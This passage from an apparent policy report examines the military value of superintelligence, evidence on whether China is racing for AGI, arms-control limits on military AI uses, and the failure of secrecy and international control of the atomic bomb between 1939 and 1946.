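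Aschenbrenner could reply that Weisiger is describing a contest between equals, whereas a country that gained decades of technology in a year would face enemies who had no time to adapt. He could add that robots would also build the factories. The two sides disagree mainly on this last point. The Gulf War is a reasonable comparison if robots can build weapons as fast as AI can design them, but a lead in research will shrink before it reaches the battlefield if people still have to build factories, test weapons and train soldiers. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* notes that armed forces take years to absorb AI, which makes a lead of a few months almost meaningless.

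Fearon has a different reply to people who credit superintelligence with unlimited powers. If it could do anything physics allows, no government could be trusted with it, including one's own, and the sensible policy would be to destroy such work everywhere. Katzke and Futerman reached a similar conclusion when they assumed the supporters' claims were true.

Fearon and Weisiger make the stronger argument about nuclear weapons, where an attack must be nearly perfect because the defender needs only one weapon to survive. They are less convincing when they rely on the weaknesses of current AI. Weisiger expects a military AGI to have blind spots because today's models make basic mistakes, but models have improved quickly and may make fewer mistakes by the time one is built.

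### The exception for cyberattacks

Both men make a partial exception for cyberattacks. A country could quickly send new attack software to thousands of targets because it would not have to build factories first. Fearon thinks an AGI that protected its owner's networks while disabling an enemy's could greatly strengthen its owner's conventional forces, at least for a while. If both sides had it, he expects the opposite effect, because neither would trust its own equipment enough to start a complicated operation.

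Weisiger is more doubtful. He points out that hackers can't easily reach a system with no outside connection, and that Russia never disabled Ukraine, though it had every reason to use its best cyberweapons there. But Russia's attacks relied on human hackers, so they are a poor guide to what models can do. By August 2026, according to ChinaTechNews, American officials were testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. The testing shows that the government takes the possibility seriously, but not that the attacks would work or would decide a war.

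### If the advantage is modest

If the first country to build AGI gained a useful but limited advantage, such as better cyberattacks and more accurate missiles, the countries that lost the race would be worse off but would survive. The harm to the United States might be greatest in a conflict over Taiwan, where Fearon thinks AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack. But the United States would still have its nuclear weapons and could catch up by copying China's methods, as China has allegedly copied American ones.

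Agreement would also be easier if the advantage were modest. Katzke and Futerman assume payoffs under which a little trust is enough for agreement. Those payoffs suit a contest over better missiles, though they looked too mild for one over survival.

If superintelligence could not disarm China, one of the critics' arguments would be weaker too, because China's leaders would have less reason to bomb American data centres, provided they knew this. But the dangers of losing control and of proliferation would remain. An AI could do serious harm without being able to win a war, and Fearon worries less about great powers than about individuals and small groups who might use AI to make biological weapons. If he is right, being first to build superintelligence would bring a government little benefit and might help arm the enemies it is least able to deter.

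A supporter could answer that even a 5 percent chance of Chinese world domination is worth spending a great deal to avoid. That is true if the programme's only downside is its cost. But a crash programme could also start a war or cause an accident, and a government would have to show that those risks together were smaller than the risk of Chinese domination it was trying to remove.

### Whether China is racing for AGI

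The claim that rivals will build AGI anyway is a forecast, and evidence could support it or count against it. A government racing for AGI would probably behave differently from one that wanted to spread AI through its economy:

| Evidence | Race for AGI | Wide adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Official goals | Deadlines for matching or exceeding human ability | Targets for use in factories, hospitals and offices |
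| Computing power | Mostly in a few enormous training runs | Mostly serving users |
| Best models | Secret | Cheap or free to download |
| State money | For training ever larger models | For cheap electricity and subsidised access |
| Leading researchers | In closed projects | Publishing their work |

Most of the public evidence suggests that China is prioritising the adoption of AI. In *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the Commission, Luong (2026) finds that China is relying on wide use instead of a single breakthrough. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 sets targets for using AI in science, industry, public services and government. Local governments have offered to cut data centres' electricity bills by up to half, and the state subsidises access to existing models. Most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, which they would be unlikely to do if they considered the models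 decisive weapons. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) sees open release as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

Chinese documents often refer to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and English writers have caused some confusion by translating this as "artificial general intelligence". Luong explains that the term means broadly capable AI, with an emphasis on uses such as raising factory output, and does not imply human-level ability, so a plan to develop it is not necessarily a plan to build AGI.

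China also spends much less. Luong cites estimates that four American companies invested at least $350 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, compared with under $40 billion for China's main cloud providers, though another estimate put the Chinese figure at $98 billion. The largest American training run in her comparison, for Grok 4, used about 33 times as much computing power as the largest Chinese one.

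But China may be spending less because it cannot buy enough chips. Luong leaves open whether China prefers its strategy or adopted it in response to American export controls. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, the Commission found in 2026 that the People's Liberation Army was trying to get Nvidia's best chips, and that Chinese companies had used such chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia. This is good evidence that China is interested in military AI, though an army would want those chips for narrow systems too. American intelligence agencies believe that Beijing aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief, but a country could lead in AI by having the most users. A secret project might also leave few public traces.

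The Commission's priorities have changed. Its top recommendation in 2025 was a new agency for economic policy towards rivals, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. In August 2026 Kuiken said its most important recommendation was a national data strategy, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026) on the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). His concern was about adoption, specifically the data that China collects from its factories and robots.

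China's priorities would be easier to judge if it had more chips. If its companies got many more and used them to serve customers, that would suggest that China focuses on adoption by choice. If they used them for one huge training run, stopped publishing weights and moved their best researchers into a state laboratory, that would be strong evidence for Kuiken's assumption.

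## The case for limiting uses and not development

Critics and supporters of a race both treat the main decision as whether to build the technology. A third group takes it for granted that armed forces will have general-purpose AI, and wants to keep it out of particular tasks. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth make this case in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), which compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, technologies that went into many weapons without being weapons themselves. A promise to use "no AI" in war would be like a promise in the 1890s to fight without anything produced by the industrial revolution. Governments would have had to decide whether a civilian railway could carry troops. Instead, they limited particular products of industry, such as submarines, poison gas and exploding bullets, with mixed success.

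### When limits work

After reviewing arms control from ancient bans on poison to recent treaties, Scharre and Lamberth concluded that a limit is most likely to succeed when it is both desirable and feasible. Governments find a limit desirable if their objections to a weapon outweigh its military value. They may object because it causes needless suffering, kills civilians indiscriminately or makes a crisis more dangerous. But military value usually matters more than these objections. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, yet most states have given up gas while the nuclear powers have kept their bombs, because gas is much less useful.

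Feasibility depends on four things:

- whether the line between permitted and forbidden is clear
- whether armed forces can obey it in practice
- whether each side can tell if the others are complying
- how many countries have to agree

On this view, whether an agreement is legally binding hardly matters. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, but they have kept to informal arrangements such as the Australia Group, which restricts exports that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In wartime, armies hold back mostly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind.

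Scharre and Lamberth named three areas where other scholars had already seen dangers: nuclear stability, autonomous weapons and cybersecurity. They gave examples of possible limits but didn't draw up a list to adopt. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, since nobody can tell from the outside whether a drone has advanced software. They could agree on how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels. They could also restrict access to specialised chips, though that would limit development as well as use.

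One of their historical findings is a problem for anyone who wants to limit uses. Complete bans, such as those on poison gas and blinding lasers, have mostly lasted, whereas rules that allowed a weapon for some purposes and not others have tended to collapse. In the early twentieth century, governments kept their submarines and bombers but accepted limits on what these could attack, then attacked the forbidden targets once they were at war. An army that keeps a general-purpose model and promises not to use it for certain tasks is in a similar position.

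Scharre and Lamberth would define the forbidden application narrowly and then ban it outright. The ban on blinding lasers, for example, covers lasers intended to blind people permanently but lets soldiers dazzle them temporarily. Complicated rules did survive for a time in American-Soviet treaties, which had only two parties and mostly governed what each side could own in peacetime.

### Limits that exist or are under discussion

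Apart from the general laws of war, governments have adopted few limits on military AI, and most of these forbid very little:

| Limit | Whom it binds | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| International humanitarian law | All parties to a conflict | Indiscriminate or disproportionate attacks, with any weapon |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | The Pentagon | Autonomous weapons that leave no room for "appropriate" human judgment |
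| US-Chinese statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | Nobody, legally | Nothing, though it affirms human control |
| Declaration of the 2026 summit on military AI | Nobody, legally | Nothing |
| Planned UN instrument on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |
| Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act | The Pentagon, if it becomes law | AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons; autonomous weapons that operators cannot stop |

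Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can select and attack targets without anybody approving the strike. Such a weapon need not use AI, and a drone that a person flies and fires remotely isn't one, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The directive permits autonomous weapons if they pass a review and their design allows commanders "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But "appropriate" has lacked a clear definition, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), so the Pentagon must follow a procedure but has a great deal of freedom in what it approves.

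The directive may already have changed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, Trump told Hegseth to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year.

Officials had by then explained why they wanted a new version of the directive. At a hearing in May, Senator Joni Ernst noted that the Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told her that the directive "absolutely needs updating", The Cipher Brief reported. He wanted machines that find mines in the Strait of Hormuz and a space-based interceptor that could hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. Nobody could usefully deliberate over each shot at that speed, which is a good reason to allow autonomy against missiles, but that reason doesn't apply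 to weapons that hunt people.

In a version of its targeting doctrine approved in April without any announcement, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also raises the possibility that American forces will need "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The official was describing current practice, so the reply doesn't contradict the doctrine's description of a possible future. The department's principles for responsible AI are weaker still. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review of military AI, described them to KJZZ as "a memo, right, at the end of the day".

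### Nuclear launch

In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not legally binding, and it covered only the decision itself. An AI system could still interpret the radar data that makes a leader think an attack has begun, or recommend which cities to hit.

By Scharre and Lamberth's tests, this is still one of the most promising limits. The line is fairly clear, only a few countries have to agree, and they give up little of military value. Its weakness is that countries can't observe what software their adversaries use in nuclear command. This may matter less than it would for other limits, because leaders have their own reasons to keep the launch decision. A leader who handed it to a machine would lose control over the most important choice a government can make and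 risk a catastrophic accident, whatever the other side did. The exception is a government so afraid of losing its leaders in a surprise attack that it wants retaliation to be automatic.

Within the United States, the rule has been less stable than the statement suggests. Guidance that accompanied Biden's National Security Memorandum-25, also from 2024, barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from critical steps in nuclear decisions. Trump's June memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". The published text of the new memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but a planned classified annex may. Because a president can revoke such a limit without Congress, some members of Congress want to put it into law.

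### The UN talks and the summit in Spain

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Any of the treaty's 128 parties can block a decision. Before the review conference of November 2026, a group of governmental experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but did not settle whether the rules would be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

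The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The committee wants governments to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

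If Scharre and Lamberth are right that legal status matters little, the failure to agree on a binding treaty is less important than which countries objected. A ban that 163 states accept will not do much if the countries that build the weapons stay out. A modest, non-binding text that the United States and Russia followed could be worth more than a strict treaty without them.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain have a similar problem. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of about 85 participating countries endorsed a declaration on human responsibility, clear chains of command and testing. The declaration was voluntary, and neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

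### The 2027 defence act

The most detailed proposal is American. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee, which has a Republican majority, finished a draft defence act that took much of its language on AI from a Democratic bill. According to the Arms Control Association, autonomous weapons and military AI would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them, intervene and shut them down
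- fall back safely to manual control
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets
- comply with the law of armed conflict

The draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would also create a record of failures and near misses. However, the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The office that would test whether these weapons work as expected has already lost many of its staff and faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

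None of this was law by the autumn. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, which included a programme to report AI incidents and weaknesses. Senate Democrats had blocked debate on 14 July, and their leader cited the fighting with Iran and the size of the budget, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House committee had also wanted a framework for deploying new models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still asking Congress to include guardrails in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

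### Trump and Xi in September 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington on 24 and 25 September. It was the first time the two had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*. Xi said their countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI "always under human control". Khaleej Times reported in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) that Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also".

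Trump and Xi agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which describes both the channel and the talks using Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence". The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

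Afterwards, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He thought it was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Michael had given senators a shorter estimate in May, of six to twelve months. Five days after the talks, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

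The summit therefore produced no limit on building or using AI. The channel is closer to the shared accident reporting that Danzig recommended. It could prevent a malfunction from looking like an attack, if somebody answers and the other side believes the explanation. People who favour limits on use can see it as a beginning, because successful agreements have often built on earlier ones. But that process was slow in the past. Scharre and Lamberth list 17 years between 1874 and 1938 in which the leading military powers met to discuss arms control, and much of what they agreed did not survive the wars that followed.

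### General-purpose models

Scharre and Lamberth published their paper seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of their examples are single-purpose machines. Rules for such machines don't transfer easily to general-purpose models. Suppose an officer has permission to use a chatbot to summarise reports. She pastes in a list of 40 buildings and asks which of them the enemy is probably using as headquarters. She then asks for a schedule of strikes, and finally for a short program that sends the coordinates to artillery units. With three requests, she has moved the model from office work to targeting without buying a weapon or installing new software. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover software that only recommends targets, and it is doubtful whether it would cover her program.

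Part of the difficulty is defining autonomous weapons. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) criticise one influential definition that covers only systems able to extend their own abilities beyond what humans expect, which leaves out most weapons already in use. Critics of the American definition say it is so broad that it includes naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Yet a model that influences a decision to kill without carrying it out can fall outside both definitions. Diplomats made a similar mistake in 1899, when they banned projectiles filled with poison gas but not canisters, and Germany exploited the gap in the First World War.

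Defenders of limits on use can answer that the rule should depend on what a system is used for, not on the system itself. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra oversight for any military system that meets two criteria. First, the system must depend on modern AI in a way that creates risks such as misidentifying targets or failing in unfamiliar conditions. Second, the AI must contribute to decisions or advice about lethal force, whether or not a human has the final say. Under this test, the officer's chatbot would need no extra oversight while it summarised routine reports, but would need it as soon as she asked about the buildings. The researchers' list of relevant systems includes Defense Llama, a language model that the company Scale AI adapted for military planning.

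Limiting uses deals well with the problem that a general-purpose system can be given new instructions. An officer could not avoid a rule about who chooses targets by rewording a prompt, just as a soldier can't avoid the law of war by picking up a different rifle. Similarly, the ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons covers chatbots as well as purpose-built systems. Suppliers can add their own limits, as Anthropic tried to do for fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans.

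A rule limiting uses would be hard to enforce because someone has to notice when a model is put to a different use, and about two million people use GenAI.mil each week. The Pentagon could log every request and flag those about targets, which would fit the Senate committee's demand for records. That might work inside one country, but a rival would have no access to the logs, and software can be changed the day after it passes an inspection.

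A human can also remain formally in charge while exercising less and less judgment. If 20 officers, each working a ten-hour shift, together review 1,000 proposed targets a day, they can spend 12 minutes on each target. If AI raises the number of proposals to 5,000 and the staff stays the same, they have less than two and a half minutes for each. A person still approves every strike, and it would be hard to show that the "appropriate" level of judgment had disappeared. A better rule would set a minimum review time or a maximum number of targets per officer, but a commander who was losing a battle would be tempted to ignore it, as navies ignored the rules for submarines.

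Even if everyone obeyed limits on use, thieves could still copy a model, accidents like those at AISI could still happen during testing, and the limits would do little to calm a rival that fears superintelligence. Supporters can reply that they are more likely to get what they want because they ask for less, and that better security and testing can deal with the remaining risks. That reply is reasonable for commercial models, which companies would develop anyway, but much less convincing for a state project to build AGI, where the greatest dangers could arise while the system was still in the laboratory.

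## Whether secrecy or international control can contain a weapon: the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1946

Limits on how a technology is used do not stop it from spreading. To prevent that, governments can keep the knowledge secret or agree to put the technology under international control. Scientists and governments tried both with the atomic bomb between 1939 and 1946, but the Soviet Union had its own bomb by August 1949.

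### Szilard's campaign for silence

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, in which a uranium atom splits after a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, realised that if each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which somebody might use to make a bomb. He had thought of chain reactions in 1933 and had later signed his patent on them over to the British navy to keep it secret.

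On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was looking for the extra neutrons. He suggested that physicists keep such results out of the journals, where Nazi Germany could read them. Joliot-Curie's team published in March. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had also found the neutrons, and asked a journal to hold back their papers while Szilard and his friends tried to change the French team's mind. The French replied that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about related work. Szilard and Fermi then published as well.

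In April the French team estimated that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons (the real figure is about 2.5). Within days Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the German war ministry that nuclear physics might yield an explosive far more powerful than any in use.

Joliot-Curie's refusal ended the campaign, but it may not have changed much. The experiment needed only modest equipment and several laboratories were hurrying to do it, so German physicists would probably have found the neutrons on their own within months. Voluntary silence works only if everyone who could make the discovery joins in, and in 1939 nobody could have identified them all.

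The war made physicists more willing to withhold their results. In 1940 Gregory Breit, an American physicist, arranged for journals to send him papers on fission before they published them, and authors agreed to withhold the sensitive ones. That year Szilard also persuaded a reluctant Fermi to withhold his finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it a good material for a reactor. In Germany Walther Bothe tested graphite that was probably impure and concluded that it would not work, so the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this mistake mattered, because the project was also short of money and political support, but it is still the best evidence that secrecy slowed a rival.

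The same silence also revealed the secret to Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist. In 1940 he had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and had published a note about it in an American journal. Early in 1942, while serving as a lieutenant in the Soviet air force, he went to a library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response and almost nothing about fission. The best-known American physicists had stopped publishing. Flerov concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

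Flerov's letter was probably not decisive, since Stalin's spies in Britain had been reporting on the bomb since 1941. But Flerov had worked out one of the war's most important secrets without any classified information. That might have been harder if American editors had kept printing harmless papers on fission under the same famous names.

### Rotblat and the spies

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, in early 1944. He thought that Germany might build one first and that only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using it. He later recalled being uneasy after General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, said at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up trying to build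 a bomb, so he left. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why.

Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, a memorandum by seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that they had lived "in constant apprehension" of a German bomb until the last day of the war in Europe. About six months before that day, Allied intelligence officers had found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved, but secrecy kept the scientists from learning this. Fear of a German bomb was the main reason these scientists gave for starting the work.

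Secrecy was less effective against Stalin. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and an American physicist, Theodore Hall, separately passed on design information. The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years, but it still had to pay to build reactors and find uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of early attempts to control the bomb, cite a historian's estimate that the Soviet project cost more than the American one.

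The Americans gave away some useful information themselves. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an official account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Groves supported publication because he wanted to justify the project's expense and set limits on what people could discuss in public. He thought the account would be of little use to the Soviets. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

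The first edition mentioned an unexpected "poisoning" of the reactors at Hanford, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Groves had the reference removed from the second edition, but the removal drew attention to the information, as had happened with the journals. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Soviet officials compared the two editions and noticed what was missing, which may have helped their engineers.

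### How long the lead would last

The Chicago scientists finished their memorandum on 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first test. They told the government that it could not keep the bomb to itself for "more than a few years". Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had given a similar warning the year before. Groves was much more confident:

| Forecaster | Date | Time for others to catch up | Year implied |
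|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Up to 4 years | By 1948 |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 3–4 years to overcome the lead, 8–10 to draw even | 1948–49 for a first bomb |
| Groves | From November 1945 | Usually 20 years | 1965 |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The forecast of when it would catch up with the United States is harder to judge, because the Soviets tested a powerful hydrogen bomb in November 1955, ten years after Hiroshima, but still had far fewer warheads.

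Franck and colleagues argued that the basic science was common knowledge, that Soviet physicists had understood its implications by 1940, and that American scientists would scatter to universities after the war and continue related work. Their forecast therefore did not depend on spying. If spying saved the Soviets one or two years, they would have taken five or six years to test a bomb without it. The Chicago forecast would then have been a little too short, but Groves's would still have been more than three times too long.

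Groves also relied on a second kind of containment, controlling the raw material. The United States and its allies were quietly buying up uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed that they controlled 97 percent of the world's output. He thought the Soviets had only poor ore and could not extract enough uranium from it. The Chicago scientists had considered this plan and rejected it. They thought it unlikely that the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the earth's land, would have no substantial deposits. They also pointed out that it was already mining radium, which occurs in uranium ore, and that there were old uranium mines in Czechoslovakia.

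Few people could argue with Groves, because the uranium purchases were secret and everyone assumed that he knew more than they did. Zaidi and Dafoe trace President Truman's belief in a long American monopoly directly to Groves. Secrecy also prevented the armed forces from planning properly. In January 1946 military planners wrote a war plan that called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country still had only about seven at the end of that year.

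Franck and colleagues also doubted that a lead in the race would make the United States safe. A rival that expected to fall behind might attack first, and they believed ten tons of atomic bombs could destroy the industry and most of the population across 500 square miles. They thought the only protection was to scatter America's cities and factories. Nobody launched such an attack, partly because each side later found ways to protect its ability to retaliate, which Franck and colleagues had not expected.

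Their best-known argument was that if the United States dropped the bomb on a Japanese city without warning, it would be very difficult to persuade other countries to trust it when it proposed to abolish such weapons. They wanted a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. They added that if an international agreement was unlikely anyway, the United States had even more reason to wait, since rivals would start late and only "on the basis of guesswork". A committee advising Truman rejected a demonstration, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

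Agreement did prove impossible, but it is hard to say how far the bombing was to blame. The Soviet Union sped up its project after Hiroshima, which fits the prediction. But Stalin had approved the project in 1942 and already knew from his spies that the Americans were building a bomb. A demonstration would have spared two cities but would not have made up for years of American secrecy towards an ally.

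In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating before it was ready. Churchill responded that Bohr was close to committing "mortal crimes". Bohr's proposal was a better way to build trust, but nobody can know whether it would have made Stalin more willing to negotiate.

### Owning the dangerous plants

The first detailed American plan for international control, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, appeared in March 1946. It was named after Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public electricity authority, but the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of it.

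Oppenheimer and the other consultants thought inspection alone would be too weak. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. If countries owned such plants, inspectors would have to account for all the material and guess what each government meant to do with it. The consultants therefore proposed that no country should own one. A new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still have power stations and research laboratories, under licence and inspection.

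This would make cheating much easier to recognise. Any uranium enrichment plant that did not belong to the Authority would be a violation in itself, whatever its owner said it was for. A country could seize the Authority's plants on its own territory, but it would have to do so openly, and other countries could respond while it converted them to making bombs. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no government could gain a large lead by seizing the ones within reach.

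The Authority would do its own research into atomic weapons so that its staff could recognize new ways to build a bomb. A Los Alamos National Laboratory history of the plan describes it as relying more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

The plan had technical and political weaknesses. The consultants hoped to make reactor fuel hard to use in a bomb by "denaturing" it, which meant mixing in another isotope of the same element. The Chicago scientists had suggested this too. Other physicists objected almost at once, and the method has never worked well enough to rely on. The plan also did not settle what would happen to America's existing bombs or when the country would stop making more. Finally, any warning the plan provided would be useful only if other governments were willing to act on it.

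### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch opened on 14 June 1946 with the words "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recalls in an article for the Carnegie Endowment. He had kept the idea of an Authority but changed much of the rest:

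| Question | Acheson-Lilienthal plan | Baruch plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | International ownership | Ownership of the most dangerous activities, licences for the rest | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| Violations | A seizure warns other countries | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly by atomic attack | Each country punishes offenders under its own law |
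| Veto in the Security Council | No change proposed | None on atomic matters | Kept |
| American bombs | Handed over in stages | Given up after controls are in place | Destroyed within three months |

Baruch also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium. The United States would have learned what the Soviet Union had before giving up anything comparable, and could then have withdrawn from the negotiations. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, their uranium and the state of their research, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to negotiate.

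Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June by proposing a treaty to ban atomic weapons. It would have required the Americans to disarm first and had few safeguards against cheating. Historians doubt that Moscow expected the Americans to accept it.

Baruch and Gromyko argued most about the veto, which was probably the least important difference between them. If a great power broke the treaty and started making bombs, the other countries would have to decide whether to go to war, and a vote in the Security Council would not settle that. Acheson and Wallace both thought Baruch was wasting his effort on the issue. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise.

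In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. No system of control could work without the Soviet Union, so its abstention effectively blocked the plan.

### Why control failed

The introduction to *The Baruch Plan*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's 1970s review of the episode, called the plan a serious attempt at control. Zaidi and Dafoe are less sure the governments were serious. They find that by mid-1946 American officials had given up hope and were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and that the Soviets were doing the same while trying to learn about the American project. Earlier supporters had been sincere, but many officials backed control only as long as it required no sacrifice from the United States.

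Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think it failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough by itself.

One obstacle to international control was that the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union did not. Any agreement had to proceed in stages, and each stage would leave one side exposed. If the Americans gave up their bombs first, the Soviets could continue developing their own in secret. If the Soviets opened their territory first, the Americans would learn what to target while still having their bombs. The final arrangement might have suited both countries, but neither could see a safe way to reach it.

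Inspection made the problem worse, because the Americans wanted enough access to be sure of catching a secret project, and with that much access they would also have learned where to bomb. Stalin also feared that foreign inspectors would weaken his hold on power. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have satisfied both governments. International ownership was supposed to reduce the need for inspectors, but somebody would still have had to search the Soviet Union for hidden mines and plants.

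Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma also requires both governments to want a deal, and it is doubtful that both did. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Many American officials thought that the United States needed its bomb to defend Europe and that a Soviet bomb was many years away. More trust would not have led to a deal between governments that preferred to have the bomb.

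Some of this was an avoidable mistake. If Truman had believed the Chicago forecast instead of Groves's, he would have known that an agreement meant giving up a monopoly of about four years, not twenty, and he might have offered more to get one. Stalin would still have had to agree to the terms.

A few people proposed to contain the bomb by force. Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had one, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war. The government did neither. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this partly to the public's weariness of war and partly to practical difficulties. The United States had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and its planners didn't know where many Soviet facilities were. Officials who were overconfident that the American monopoly would last also saw no reason to hurry.

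This is some evidence against the view that a country will attack a rival's project whenever it fears the result. But the evidence is weak because the Americans were ahead, and supporters of sabotage as a deterrent worry mostly about what a country will do when it is behind and running out of time.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the 1946 attempt at international control is a single case and that a few different decisions might have changed its outcome. They list conditions that might have allowed an agreement, such as Stalin's death in 1945, fewer quarrels over Europe, or two countries with roughly equal forces. The last condition suggests that the best time to agree may be before anyone has the weapon, when no country has a monopoly to give up, although that is also when governments know least about what they are agreeing to.

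### A request to pause cryptography research

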